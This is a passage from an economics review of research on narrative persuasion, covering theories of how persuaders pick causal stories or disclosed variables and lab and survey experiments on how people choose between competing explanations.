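When there are more than two groups, a party can do better by claiming credit for keeping another group out of power. Eliaz and colleagues describe a country where only a hawkish policy can produce good national security. The Right and the Centre support that policy when it is in force, while the two factions of the Left oppose it. Security is therefore better, on average, when the Left is out of power. The Centre can use this correlation to win support for a dovish policy, which its voters prefer, by promising to keep the Left out of government. It may even govern with one faction of the Left and blame the other. A coalition loses the support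 of any group it excludes, so the best scapegoats are groups that are small or hard to mobilise.

These stories spread when more groups have their own parties, because voters can then see who was in government when things went well. Eliaz and colleagues compare them with arguments about American inflation, in which some people recalled that food and petrol were cheaper under Donald Trump without saying what he would do about prices.

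The politicians in this theory compete freely to supply stories. In a related model by Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), news media supply the stories, and the model assumes that hopeful audiences pay more attention. When several outlets compete, false stories survive even though the audience also gets complete information. Competition also leaves some consumers worse off.

### What people believed during the pandemic

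Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2024), in *Competing Narratives in Action*, tested a theory of this type on survey data from the Covid-19 pandemic. Nearly 9,000 American adults answered questions every two to four weeks between March 2020 and July 2021. They said how likely they thought they were to catch the virus, which precautions they were taking, and whether they thought each one was effective.

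Angrisani and colleagues treat the answers about effectiveness as a choice between two causal graphs. In both graphs, the state of the pandemic affects people's behaviour and their risk of infection, but only one has an arrow from precautions to infection.

People often changed their minds about whether avoiding restaurants and bars was effective. 65% switched at least once, and the average was 3.6 switches per person. Belief in effectiveness rose and fell with the perceived risk of infection. Of those who thought avoiding restaurants was effective, 81% avoided them, compared with 26% of those who didn't think so. People who followed both Fox News, which promoted doubts about precautions, and public health officials were more likely to switch than one would expect from the effect of each source alone.

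The theory explains the switching by hope. Suppose that precautions reduce the risk of infection by 2 percentage points and three quarters of people take them. Someone who thinks precautions are useless expects to face the average risk, which is only half a point higher than a careful person's. That belief is comforting and saves the trouble of staying at home, so people will give it up only if taking precautions bothers them less than an extra half point of risk would. When infections surge, precautions make a bigger difference, so more people find it worthwhile to believe in them. As with sanctions, the story against a policy becomes more attractive as the policy spreads, in this case because careful people bring down the average risk.

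A theory in which people simply learn from evidence does not easily explain beliefs that keep switching back and forth, but the switching may have other causes. News coverage and official warnings also intensified with each wave, and people may have responded to these rather than to their hopes. Angrisani and colleagues counted anyone who chose less than "somewhat effective" on a five-point scale as believing that a precaution was ineffective, so a small change of opinion could register as a switch. However, random changes of this sort would not follow the waves of infection.

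People might also have meant that a precaution made little difference at the time because the risk was low. To check this, Angrisani and colleagues asked about condoms and HIV, and about tetanus vaccination, while varying the risk or telling people it was practically zero. About 75% called the measure effective in both cases, and the number of sexual partners did not significantly affect the answers about condoms. This supports their interpretation, although people may have firmer views on condoms and tetanus than they had on a new virus.

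They then calibrated the theory, treating the 35% of people who always believed in avoiding restaurants as rational and letting the rest choose by hope. The predicted rises and falls match the survey well, but there are only 12 monthly observations. The predicted levels match only after scaling up the benefit of precautions, because people greatly overestimated their risk of infection. The theory explains 62.2% of the variation in behaviour over time, while a version in which everyone is rational explains 61.7%. The evidence for choice by hope therefore comes almost entirely from people's stated beliefs, since the rational version cannot produce any switching of beliefs.

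Angrisani and colleagues estimate that infections would have been 2.5% to 4.6% lower if everyone had believed that precautions work. If deaths had fallen in proportion, this would have saved between 15,000 and 28,000 of the roughly 605,000 Americans who had died by July 2021. Using the same method, they estimate that making all eight precautions compulsory for 16 months would have reduced infections by 24%. The estimates leave out any benefit from infecting fewer other people, which would make them too low. But they also assume that the precautions caused the whole difference in infections between people who took them and people who didn't. In a regression that holds the other seven precautions fixed, people who washed their hands were more likely to report an infection later, and washing is unlikely to have been the cause.

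## Does an MBA raise pay? Choosing which variables the receiver sees

The public in the sanctions debate could have avoided its mistake by comparing the two policies directly. The receivers that Burkovskaya and Starkov study make every such comparison, but only among the variables the persuader lets them see.

In Burkovskaya and Starkov's main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises pay. People with MBAs do earn more, but only because ability and social skills help people both to get the degree and to earn more. Experience also raises pay, but it is unrelated to who gets an MBA. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume only for the sake of argument that the degree itself doesn't raise pay. They cite an American study in which allowing for other differences between people lowers the estimated lifetime gain from a graduate degree by only about 20%.

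A naive employee asks only that the data not contradict the graph, which people in experiments are good at checking. To persuade this employee, the school just has to point out that MBAs and high pay go together. A sophisticated employee also wants every rival graph ruled out, and high earners might be more likely to take MBAs. The school therefore adds experience, with the slogan "Experience + MBA = More Pay!"

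### How experience rules out the rival explanation

In a made-up group of 400 people, 100 have both ability and social skills, 200 have only one of the two, and 100 have neither. Half of each group is experienced. Among those with both qualities, 80% have an MBA, compared with 50% of those with one and 20% of those with neither. People are high earners if they have at least two of ability, social skills and experience, so the degree has no effect on pay.

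The employee sees only degrees, experience and pay:

| | High earners among 100 people with an MBA | High earners among 100 people without one |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 90 | 60 |
| Inexperienced | 40 | 10 |

MBA holders earn more at both levels of experience. Experience therefore can't explain the link between the degree and pay, so the employee connects the two. Experienced people earn more with or without an MBA, so the employee also connects experience and pay. But exactly half of the people at each level of experience have an MBA, so the employee has no reason to connect experience and the degree.

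Pay is now in the middle, and the employee has to decide which way the arrows point. If high pay led people to take MBAs, the degree would be more common among experienced people, because they earn more, but it isn't. A chain from degree to pay to experience would also make the degree and experience correlated. Only a collider, with both arrows pointing at pay, keeps them unrelated.

If pay is a collider, having an MBA and having experience should be correlated among people with the same pay. They are correlated among high earners, where 80% of inexperienced people have an MBA, compared with 60% of experienced people. No other graph of these three variables fits, so the employee concludes that the MBA raises pay.

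The real reason for the 80% is that anyone who earns a lot without experience must have both ability and social skills, and such people usually have MBAs. The employee has reasoned correctly from true data but considered too few variables.

### What a persuader can prove

The school could succeed because pay does not affect the degree. Theorem 1 states that if one thing causes another, no selection of variables can convince a sophisticated receiver that the causation runs the other way. Whatever the persuader leaves out, at least one graph that fits the remaining data keeps the true direction. A persuader can therefore make two variables with a common cause look like cause and effect, but can't reverse the direction of a real effect, although this limit does not hold for a naive receiver.

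Burkovskaya and Starkov call experience an obvious cause because it affects pay and is unrelated to the degree. When no obvious cause exists, a suitable pair of variables may work instead. Suppose an autocrat suppresses opinion polls, claiming that they sway voters, when in fact they only reflect what voters already think. The opposition can point to the economy and to events abroad. Assume that these are unrelated to each other and affect the polls only by changing people's opinions. If polls swayed voters, opinion would be a collider, caused by both the polls and the economy, and the two would be correlated at any given level of opinion. There is no such correlation, so opinion must drive the polls.

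Without either kind of evidence, the persuader may need to reveal any number of variables, or may have no way to succeed.

Theorem 2 concerns a persuader who wants to reveal as few variables as possible. It assumes that two causes of the same thing are uncorrelated unless an arrow joins them. The persuader then does best either to propose a direct link between the two variables of interest or to stay silent. The school gains nothing by adding that an MBA teaches people to negotiate and that negotiating raises pay. The drug company that used a blood marker to promote its drug did need an intermediate step, because its audience never saw the direct correlation between the drug and survival. Here the receiver sees everything about the disclosed variables, so an intermediate step only adds another claim to prove. But the theorem is only about the number of variables, and a real employee might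 find the school's claim easier to believe if the school explained the mechanism.

### Why it is harder to deny a link

The employer would have to pay for the MBA and wants to show that it is worthless. An honest employer might start by explaining that able people are more likely to have the degree and also earn more. The figures for the same 400 people show why this isn't enough:

| People compared | High earners with an MBA | High earners without one |
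|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 65% | 35% |
| Those with ability | 81% | 64% |
| Those without ability | 36% | 19% |
| Those with ability and social skills | 100% | 100% |
| Those with one of the two | 50% | 50% |
| Those with neither | 0% | 0% |

Allowing for ability narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to about 17. The employee accepts that ability matters but still believes the MBA raises pay. The gap disappears only when the employer mentions social skills too. According to Proposition 3, removing a link requires revealing variables that together account for the whole correlation. Here, the employer would have to reveal every common cause, even if there were 20.

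Burkovskaya and Starkov think this helps explain why many people believe that immigration raises crime, although the causal studies cited in the paper find no overall effect. Immigrants tend to settle in cities and poorer areas, where crime is higher, so immigration and crime are correlated. A study can isolate the effect of immigration without identifying these common causes, and anyone who looks at the ordinary figures will still see the correlation.

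Sometimes there is only one common cause. In the 1940s and 1950s, the American doctor Benjamin Sandler argued that sugar caused polio, because epidemics came in summer, when children ate more ice cream. Sales of ice cream, biscuits and Coca-Cola fell substantially in Asheville, North Carolina, where he practised. Warm weather led children to eat more ice cream and also brought them together in swimming pools, where polio spread. But even this explanation would not force the receiver in the theory to give up Sandler's view, because the same correlations would appear if eating ice cream warmed the weather and warm weather caused polio. The receiver reasons from correlations alone, so it can't use the knowledge real people have that ice cream doesn't affect the weather.

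Reversing a false belief can take much less. Under Theorem 3, showing the receiver one obvious cause is enough to refute an arrow that points the wrong way or represents an effect that doesn't exist, whatever else the receiver knows. If the true effect runs in the opposite direction, a pair of variables like those in the polling example can also refute the arrow. This requires the assumption behind Theorem 2 and data that would identify the whole true graph if the receiver saw every variable. The theorem also covers naive receivers, since even they reject what the data contradict. No disclosure can refute a true arrow, or a graph whose only fault is leaving things out.

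This lets the employer keep the employee by revealing one variable instead of two, though the resulting explanation is false. Suppose some people get MBAs because they won a scholarship lottery. Winning makes the degree more likely but has nothing to do with pay. If the employer mentions only the lottery, the reasoning that worked for the school now leads the employee to conclude that high pay causes people to take MBAs. The employee therefore stays in the job.

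The employer must speak before the school does. Once the employee knows about both experience and the lottery, no graph of the four variables fits the data, so the second speaker has no graph to propose. An employer who speaks second can still reveal ability and social skills, but a school in that position has no way to win. A regulator who reveals both common causes at the outset permanently refutes both false stories. By contrast, when people choose explanations by fit, whoever speaks last has the advantage.

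A persuader can even use a true correction to replace a naive receiver's true belief. Suppose that high pay leads people to take MBAs. The employee knows this but also wrongly believes that driving an expensive car raises pay. The school refutes the belief about cars by pointing out that people who inherit money buy expensive cars too, and that inheritance is unrelated to pay. The employee then discards the whole graph and accepts the school's replacement, in which the MBA raises pay. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this "persuasion by nitpicking". They acknowledge that people might drop only the faulty arrow, which seems more natural and would make them harder to deceive.

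### Causes nobody has mentioned

The school's argument works only if the employee never wonders whether something else explains both the degree and the pay. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that receivers are unaware of any variables they have not seen. This is an odd assumption about receivers they call sophisticated, since an unmentioned common cause is one of the first objections students of statistics learn.

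An employee who did consider a hidden common cause would learn less from the school's figures. The employee could still rule out that high pay leads people to take MBAs, but could not tell whether the MBA raises pay or a hidden cause affects both, because the degree would be unrelated to experience in either case.

Burkovskaya and Starkov are reluctant to allow for hidden causes because people could use them to explain any data at all, as they do with God's will and conspiracy theories. That is true of a receiver who will attribute any pattern to coincidence, but their own theory assumes that variables are never unrelated by accident. Under that assumption, the evidence about the polls still holds for a receiver who suspects a hidden cause. If something hidden had moved both opinion and the polls, the polls would have been correlated with the economy among cases with the same level of opinion.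 A suspicious receiver should therefore ask for evidence of that kind and give less weight to a single obvious cause.

As a compromise, Burkovskaya and Starkov suggest a receiver who considers hidden causes only when no other graph fits. The school can still deceive this employee, but the employer can now use the lottery to respond effectively. Since no graph without a hidden cause fits both experience and the lottery, the employee infers that something unseen affects both the degree and pay, and correctly concludes that neither affects the other. The employer doesn't have to identify ability or social skills. Much of the difficulty of denying a link therefore comes from assuming that receivers never consider hidden causes.

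Economists already treat lotteries in much this way. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite a Swiss experiment that distributed vouchers for adult education by lottery. More people took courses, but average earnings a year later were not significantly higher. This suggests that the courses did little for pay in that time, and it gives no reason to infer that high pay makes people take courses. The same caution applies to the research they cite on trade unions, which compared American workplaces where a vote to unionise narrowly passed with others where it narrowly failed, and found no significant differences. They take this to show that high wages lead to unions, but a hidden common cause of both would produce the same result.

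The theory also assumes that everyone has unlimited data. In practice, a finding that two things are unrelated usually means that the sample was too small to show a relation. Many business schools ask applicants for work experience, so experienced people are probably at least slightly more likely to have MBAs. If they are, the employee would have to connect those two variables as well, and the data would no longer determine the direction of any arrow. Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that imperfect data would make new claims harder to prove but would also weaken the support for existing beliefs. A later sample might also undo a refutation.

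### Receivers who check a single case

In *Wasonian Persuasion*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2025) consider the other extreme, where people look at hardly any data. In their model, patients test a drug company's claim against a few past cases, without a prior or a causal graph. In the simplest version, each patient looks at one random case and takes the drug only if that case confirms the claim.

Suppose the company promises that its drug will cure people. Only a patient who took the drug and recovered is evidence for this promise. If 30% of past patients took it, fewer than 30% of new patients will come across such a case, so fewer of them will take it. This decline repeats until sales fall to nothing, however good the drug is.

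The company does better by warning that nobody recovers without its drug. An untreated person who stayed ill confirms this claim. If half of untreated patients recover anyway, sales settle at one third of patients however bad the drug is, because two thirds go untreated and half of those stay ill. The patients never compare treated people with untreated ones, so the company can mislead them without a common cause or even a correlation.

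When patients look at two or more cases and a single counterexample puts them off, a company with a good enough drug should claim that everyone who takes it is cured. A company with a poor drug should claim that nobody who stayed ill had taken it. The two claims are logically equivalent, but different cases confirm them.

Eliaz and Rubinstein also let two companies compete for patients who look at cases until one confirms or refutes either company's claim. If one drug cures half of those who take it and the other cures nobody, their formula gives the useless drug about 39% of the market. Its maker wins these customers entirely with negative claims about the rival.

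### Persuaders who shape both the evidence and its meaning

The business school chose among existing facts, but a persuader might also decide what evidence to produce and then interpret it. *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (Ichihashi and Meng, 2021) studies a persuader who designs an experiment and, once the result is in, may offer a different account of how the experiment works. The receiver adopts that account if it fits the result at least as well as the true account does.

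Suppose a health agency wants people to wear masks, and the public thinks there is a 50% chance that masks work. The agency runs a perfect trial, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the trial fails, the agency says it would have failed whether or not masks work. Failure had a 100% chance under this explanation and only 50% under the true one, so the public accepts the agency's explanation, ignores the result and stays at 50%. If the trial succeeds, the agency reports it honestly and the public becomes certain that masks work.

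The agency may not claim that a failed trial is a sign that masks work, because Ichihashi and Meng rule out such reversals as unreasonable. Without this rule, a persuader could produce any belief by running a meaningless experiment with enough possible results.

This kind of spin can leave the public better off. Suppose the share of people who wear masks is the square root of their confidence that masks work, so that 71% wear them at 50% confidence. If people read every result correctly, the trial would lead either everybody or nobody to wear a mask, an average of 50%, so the agency would prefer not to run it. If the agency can explain away a failure, the average is 85%, so it runs the trial. The public then learns the truth when masks work, and is no worse informed than before when they don't. But if the agency would have run an honest trial anyway, its spin only does harm.

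Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*, show how a false story and slanted news can reinforce each other. In their "American dream" example, readers are aspiring entrepreneurs who can pay to try to be first with a new product. Being first is sometimes worthless, and it is harder when it is valuable. The media outlet that raises readers' hopes most tells them that success depends only on their own efforts, and reports some bad opportunities as good ones.

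Suppose that half of all opportunities are valuable, and that entrepreneurs who invest come first 20% of the time in valuable opportunities and 80% of the time in worthless ones. If the news were accurate, people would invest only in valuable opportunities and succeed 20% of the time. If the outlet praises every opportunity and people always invest, the success rate rises to 50%. Readers who believe that only effort matters then expect a 50% chance of success in the valuable opportunities they dream about, although the true chance is 20%. The slanted news makes the false story attractive by changing when people invest, which raises the success rate that readers see.

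## How people choose between explanations in experiments

Pat accepts whichever model fits the data best, the public in the sanctions debate accepts the most hopeful story, and the employee thinking about an MBA rejects any graph that the data contradict. Economists had little direct evidence for these rules when they built theories on them. In four recent experiments, researchers showed people some data with one or more explanations and recorded what they then believed or did. People used all three rules to some extent. They also averaged rival explanations and made cautious choices, both of which the theories mostly leave out.

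### Whether a better fit persuades

Barron and Fries tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory in an experiment about a made-up company. An adviser and an investor both see whether the company succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They know it changed its chief executive once, and that the new one has been in charge for between two and eight of those years. The chance of success is constant under each chief executive and could be anything from 0 to 100%. The investor has to estimate the chance of success under the current chief executive.

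The adviser sends a narrative of three numbers: the current chance of success, the chance under the previous chief executive, and the year the chief executive changed. Only the investor's estimate of the first number affects anybody's pay. A third of advisers earn more if that estimate is high, a third if it is low, and a third if it is accurate. Investors know this but don't know which kind of adviser they have.

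The adviser can make her claim about the current chance of success fit the record better by adjusting the other two numbers. Suppose the company failed in years 1, 4 and 9 and succeeded in the rest. In the best-fitting narrative, the chief executive changed after year 4 and the chance of success rose from 50% to 83%. An adviser who wants a low estimate might claim that the current chance is only 50%. If she changes nothing else, the record is 23% as probable under her narrative as under the best-fitting one. If she also says that the change came after year 8 and that the previous chief executive succeeded 75% of the time, this ratio rises to 66%. The current chief executive then has one success and one failure, so a 50% chance looks much more reasonable. Barron and Fries use this ratio as their measure of fit.

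A strategic investor in cheap-talk theories would ignore these supporting details, since an adviser can make them up as easily as the claim itself. He would ignore the adviser completely if she knew nothing that he didn't. Barron and Fries therefore ran two versions of the experiment. In March 2022, 180 advisers learned the true numbers before writing to 180 investors. In June 2023, another 180 advisers saw only the ten years of results, and their 180 investors knew that the advisers had seen nothing else. Everybody played ten rounds.

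The participants were recruited through Prolific, an online platform. They received £3.50 and could win another £3.75. An investor's chance of winning depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen estimate, but the incentive to be precise was weak. In the first version, investors whose adviser had a reason to mislead them were wrong by about 15 percentage points on average, and an error of that size cost them only 9 pence in expected winnings.

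In both versions of the experiment, advisers moved investors in the direction the advisers wanted, even when investors knew the advisers had no extra information. The effect was modest. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025), the registration of a later experiment, puts it at 4.8 percentage points when both sides saw the same data.

The advisers seem to have understood that fit with the data matters. Those who wanted a high estimate overstated the chance of success under the current chief executive and understated it under the previous one, and those who wanted a low estimate did the opposite. They earned nothing directly from what they said about the previous chief executive, so those claims could help them only by making the rest of their account more believable.

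To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries had the June 2023 participants play five more rounds with a second, computerised adviser. The computer always gave the true current chance of success. In four of the rounds, it supported this figure with either the best-fitting details or random ones. Investors saw both advisers' narratives, without knowing which came from the computer, and had to choose one. They chose the human adviser's narrative 7.8 percentage points less often when the computer's details were the best-fitting ones than when they were random. The direct effect of fit may be larger, because the human advisers saw the computer's narrative before writing their own and responded to it.

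Human advisers responded roughly as the theory predicts. On Barron and Fries's scale from 0 to 1, they raised the fit of their own narratives by almost 0.3 for each additional point of fit in the computer's. As the computer's fit rose from 0 to 1, advisers with a reason to mislead also moderated their claims, but only by about 5 percentage points. The note to these results defines bias in a way that would reverse this second finding, but that looks like a slip.

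### Choosing a story over the truth

In the remaining round, the computer gave the true value of all three numbers. Investors still chose the human adviser's narrative 49% of the time.

They did about as well as chance, so the result shows that they couldn't recognise the truth, not that they especially liked invented stories. A third of the human advisers were also trying to be accurate. As with the founder's record, some false set of numbers nearly always fits better than the truth.

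Investors were also inconsistent. Barron and Fries estimate the amount of error in investors' choices across all five rounds. Their estimate implies that investors would choose a perfectly fitting narrative over one that made the record impossible only about 80% of the time. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, they would always choose it. Advisers seem to have expected such mistakes, because their narratives are easier to explain on that assumption.

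Another 360 participants, recruited in June 2023, all received real advisers' claims about the current chance of success, but only half of them saw the rest of the narrative. On average, the supporting details made no difference. According to the estimates, however, the worst possible details left investors about 3 percentage points further from the adviser's claim than if she had given no explanation, while the best ones brought them less than 1 point closer.

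### Three protections that didn't work

Barron and Fries also tried to protect investors from misleading advice. They recruited 180 people for each of three variations on the version in which advisers know the truth. The table shows how each variation changed investors' average error when the adviser had a reason to mislead them. Without protection, the average error was 15.3 percentage points.

| Protection | Why it might help | Change in average error |
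|---|---|---|
| Investors learn what their adviser is paid for | They can discount biased advice | −0.7 points |
| Investors explain the data themselves first | They have a better default model | +0.5 points |
| Advisers can't see the company's results | They can't fit a story to the data | −0.1 points |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 2 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

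When investors were told how their adviser was paid, their estimates depended much less on whether the adviser wanted a high or a low number. But about 30% of the narratives from advisers with a reason to mislead were true, and investors could not tell which. Compared with investors who knew nothing about their adviser's pay, they were about 1.6 points closer to the truth when the adviser lied and 2.4 points further away when she was honest. Only the difference between these two effects is statistically significant, but it suggests that disclosure achieved so little overall because it led investors to discount true narratives as well as false ones.

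Investors did no better when their advisers couldn't see the data. This is the most awkward result for the theory, in which persuaders owe much of their power to speaking after they know what happened. Without the data, advisers should have found it harder to write a convincing false story. But the test was not severe, because these advisers still knew the true numbers. They could guess roughly what the data looked like, and they could also choose a false story close enough to the truth to fit most possible datasets.

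An investor who ignores an adviser who knows the truth loses real information. Distrust should do less harm when advisers see only what investors see, because they have no additional facts to offer. Barron and Fries planned to test disclosure under that condition on some of the 720 participants in an experiment they registered in February 2025. They also planned a blunter version, in which an on-screen warning reminds investors that the adviser has a conflict of interest and no additional information.

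Committing to a position may give people some protection from persuasion, though not always in a healthy way. Fries describes an experiment with Barron in which participants could choose to take a stake in a company's success or failure. They were then sceptical of narratives that contradicted their choice, but more open to a narrative that fit the data very well. In another experiment, by Fries and Tony Fan, exposure to a popular narrative that fit the data well made people's beliefs more extreme and led them to overreact to recent data.

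### Following one model or combining two

When investors have to choose between two narratives, their choice cannot show whether they would have preferred to believe each one partly. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) let people give any answer, and removed the persuader so that distrust could not affect the answers.

Aina and Schneider's experiment builds on a standard task in which people see a ball drawn from an urn and judge a state they can't see, such as which urn it came from. Participants normally know how likely each colour is in each state. Here they saw two models that gave different probabilities for the colours and led to opposite conclusions about the state. The experimenters had picked one of the models at random as the true one. They also told participants how likely each state was under each model, given the ball drawn, so nobody had to apply Bayes'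 rule within a model. Participants only had to decide how much weight to give each model's answer, which they did in seven tasks.

The main rules for choosing between explanations are easiest to compare in the disputed election. The voter starts out 70% confident that Bob will really win and has heard two stories, one that the count is fair and the other that officials have rigged it. The last two columns show what she would believe under each rule if she initially thought the two stories equally likely.

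| Rule | Share of beliefs in the experiment | Voter's belief if officials announce a win | Voter's belief if officials announce a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the better-fitting model | About a third | 99.6% | 82% |
| Weight the models as if the data said nothing about them | 18% | 52% | 42% |
| Follow the worse-fitting model | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Weight the models by Bayes' rule | 8% | 82% | 61% |

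Aina and Schneider call the second rule one-stage updating. Someone who uses it learns about the state from the data but ignores that the same data make one of the models more credible. The opposite mistake is to treat the better-fitting model as certainly true.

Most of the 12% who followed the worse-fitting model probably meant to follow the better-fitting one but picked the wrong one. Aina and Schneider also tested whether people prefer the more informative model, as Yang's work suggests, or favour a model for reasons unrelated to the data, but neither explanation predicted the answers well. If the beliefs of this 12% are mostly mistakes, nearly half of all beliefs came from people trying to find the better-fitting model and rely on it alone.

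More than 40% of people used the same rule in all seven tasks, and 60% used one rule in a majority of them. The differences between people are therefore partly systematic, and an average belief would describe almost nobody.

Only Bayes' rule makes the voter more confident after a win and less confident after a loss. The other three rules move her belief in the same direction whichever result officials announce. Aina and Schneider looked for such same-direction shifts by showing participants the same pair of models twice, sometimes with a different result. In half of the resulting pairs of beliefs, both beliefs were above the starting probability or both were below it. The most common pair came from following the better-fitting model each time.

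This confirms the main prediction of Aina's election theory in a setting where no one had any reason to prefer one answer, so wishful thinking can't explain the result, as it might among disappointed voters. But the result could also have causes other than people following the better-fitting model. One-stage updating produced the second most common pair, and in the election example it would make the voter less confident in Bob both times. If a persuader gave such an audience contradictory stories, some people's beliefs would move in the opposite direction from the one intended.

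Aina and Schneider then changed the task in several ways. They withheld the probability that each model was true, made participants click to see what each model implied, used models that agreed on the direction of the change, or added a third model. In one task, the third model gave exactly the answer that Bayes' rule gives for the whole problem. Following the best-fitting model remained the most common choice throughout, including in that task.

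### Opposite stories from one dataset

In both of these experiments, the explanations differ in the probabilities they assign. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) tested stories about what causes what, using the factorisation formula from the sanctions example.

Their participants studied a short list of cases with three variables: a choice, BLUE or GREEN; an outcome, ON or OFF; and a third variable, Z, which could be either of two symbols. In the most important dataset, these combinations were equally common:

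| Choice | Z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BLUE | Letter | ON |
| BLUE | Hash | OFF |
| GREEN | Hash | ON |
| GREEN | Hash | OFF |

The data in this experiment have the same structure as the sanctions record, without the political content. BLUE corresponds to hawkish policy, the letter to strong nationalism, and ON to the regime's survival, although here participants wanted ON. The outcome was ON half the time with either choice. Participants decided how often to choose BLUE, earned more when the outcome was ON, and paid a cost that rose as they moved away from an even split. The best policy was therefore an even split, which anyone could work out by counting rows in the data.

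They then heard a story that combined a true observation with advice on what to choose. In the chain narrative, the observation was that the letter appears only with BLUE and that the outcome is always ON when the letter appears, and the advice was to choose BLUE more often. In the collider narrative, the observation was that BLUE always leads to OFF when Z is a hash, and the advice was to choose GREEN more often to counteract this. As with sanctions, the factorisation formula makes BLUE look better to someone who accepts the chain graph and GREEN look better to someone who accepts the collider graph.

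The two stories moved people's choices in opposite directions, as the formula predicts, both online and in a laboratory. The effect remained when Charles and Kendall made the correlations weaker or harder to notice. To check whether participants were just following the advice at the end of each story, Charles and Kendall also used a dataset in which the three variables were unrelated. Participants' choices with that dataset ruled out both obedience and inattention as explanations for the results.

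In some datasets the choice did affect the outcome, which was ON two thirds of the time with GREEN but only one third with BLUE. The chain narrative still led many people to choose BLUE more than half the time, so it could cost them money as well as mislead them.

When participants heard both stories, their average choice fell between those they made after hearing each one alone. This could happen if some people fully accepted one story and the rest accepted the other, so in a follow-up Charles and Kendall asked people how likely they thought each causal model was. They found that 92% gave both some probability. Most people therefore did not commit completely to one story, though they may still have strongly favored one, since even a probability of 5% would count.

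People who heard both stories tended to make smaller mistakes, because the stories pulled them in opposite directions and averaging moved them closer to the best policy, which lay in between. Averaging might not have helped with two chain narratives about different variables, since both could have pulled people in the same direction.

### Stories people tell themselves

Many participants chose wrongly before they heard any narrative. Even in the dataset where the choice made no difference, their first decisions often departed from the even split, and about half of them leaned in the direction the chain narrative would have led them. Chain narratives also led to larger departures from the even split than collider narratives.

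To see what people were thinking, Charles and Kendall asked another group to study the data and write advice for later participants, and paid them for doing it well. About half of the advice described a causal relationship that didn't exist. Around 15% of it closely resembled the chain narrative, and hardly any resembled the collider. The people who wrote chain narratives passed on their own mistakes without meaning to deceive their readers.

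Participants also found it easier to think of real-life examples of chains than of colliders. This may matter in politics, for example in the sanctions debate, where the doves' story is a chain and the hawks' is a collider. If people find chains easier to think of and to believe, the hawks would do better with their alternative story about economic hardship.

These results also qualify Schwartzstein and Sunderam's assumption that people can judge explanations but can't easily invent them. The participants invented explanations readily but struggled to invent good ones. A persuader may therefore face receivers whose default model is already false, and will need less effort to persuade those who have already arrived at the persuader's false explanation on their own.

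### Rejecting stories that contradict the data

In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) found people much harder to fool. Participants in their laboratory experiment chose an investment, which might affect the payout directly, through two other variables, or not at all. They had to follow one of two advisers. Each proposed a causal graph, fitted it to data from the true process, and recommended the best investment according to that graph. The advisers explained their graphs in ordinary words and diagrams, and one or both graphs could be wrong.

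Participants could check the graphs against 18 charts. Six showed how each pair of variables was related, and the other 12 showed the same relationships with a third variable held fixed. For example, if an adviser says that investment raises demand and demand raises the payout, investment and demand should rise together. A chart that shows no relation between them is enough to reject the story. Nobody told participants which charts to look at or what the charts should show if a graph was right.

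Three fifths of participants consistently rejected graphs that the data contradicted, whatever kind of error the graph contained. Another fifth noticed a contradiction only if it appeared in a simple comparison of two variables. Half of this group noticed it only when the graph had a direct arrow between the two variables, and missed contradictions involving an indirect effect or a common cause. The final fifth did not use the data consistently.

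Participants did about as well as students at other universities and financial professionals on a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, and they had little training in statistics. Their political position did not predict how well they chose between explanations, and neither did how extreme that position was.

Ambuehl and Thysen attribute this success to the task, which only required people to see whether two things were related. People are often bad at calculating exact probabilities, but they didn't have to do that here. Participants looked mostly at charts on which the two graphs disagreed. When both graphs were wrong, they tended to follow the one with fewer contradictions, even if the other recommended an investment closer to the best one.

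Few participants looked at the chart showing how the payout varied with the investment, and almost none relied on it alone, although they could have used it to estimate how much to invest without a causal graph. Most participants instead protected themselves by testing the stories, which works only when someone has collected data on every variable in the story.

Ambuehl and Thysen also tripled the stakes, so that some participants could earn up to $90, and found no change. This suggests that those who failed to detect contradictions lacked the ability and not the motivation. (The paper's introduction says the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

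### Caution more often than hope

Some people can't or won't work out which graph is wrong, and Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment shows how they choose. Suppose the advisers' predictions are as follows, using illustrative figures:

| | Payoff if adviser A is right | Payoff if adviser B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | $30 | $5 |
| Follow B | $20 | $22 |

Eliaz and Spiegler's public would follow A, who promises $30 against B's $22. A cautious person would follow B, which guarantees at least $20.

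In the main experiment, only about a fifth of participants ever chose on the basis of such promises, and nearly all of those choices were cautious. To find out what the rest would do, Ambuehl and Thysen ran a version in which participants couldn't examine the graphs and the data. In that version, two thirds of participants chose cautiously and one third chose the most hopeful promise.

Even that third may overstate the appeal of hope, because some participants may have misread the advisers' figures. Each adviser stated what participants would earn by following his recommendation and what they would earn by following his rival's. In the example, A would announce $30 and $20, and B would announce $22 and $5. The worst result of following A is therefore the $5 that B announced. Someone who mistook each adviser's two figures for the possible results of following that adviser would compare a worst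 result of $20 for A with $5 for B, and would choose A out of caution.

When Ambuehl and Thysen set out the payoffs option by option, as in the table, the share of hopeful choices fell to a tenth. Another version, which included choices where one option was plainly worse than the other, confirmed that presenting the figures adviser by adviser leads people to make errors. Politicians and salespeople normally present their promises this way, so the errors matter outside the laboratory, whatever people really prefer.

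The experiment counts against the idea that people generally choose the more hopeful explanation, but it doesn't test Eliaz and Spiegler's argument that a single voter loses little by holding a pleasant belief. Each of Ambuehl and Thysen's participants bore the full cost of following the wrong adviser, and had little time to enjoy being hopeful before getting paid. Voters could still choose the more hopeful explanation even if investors would not. The survey evidence from the pandemic is consistent with that possibility, but also with other explanations.

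### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave people different opportunities to catch a false explanation and different ways of responding to it:

| Experiment | Could the data rule out an explanation? | What people could choose | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barron and Fries, with a rival adviser | Hardly ever | One of two narratives | Better fit helps, with many errors |
| Aina and Schneider | No | Any probability | Following the better-fitting model |
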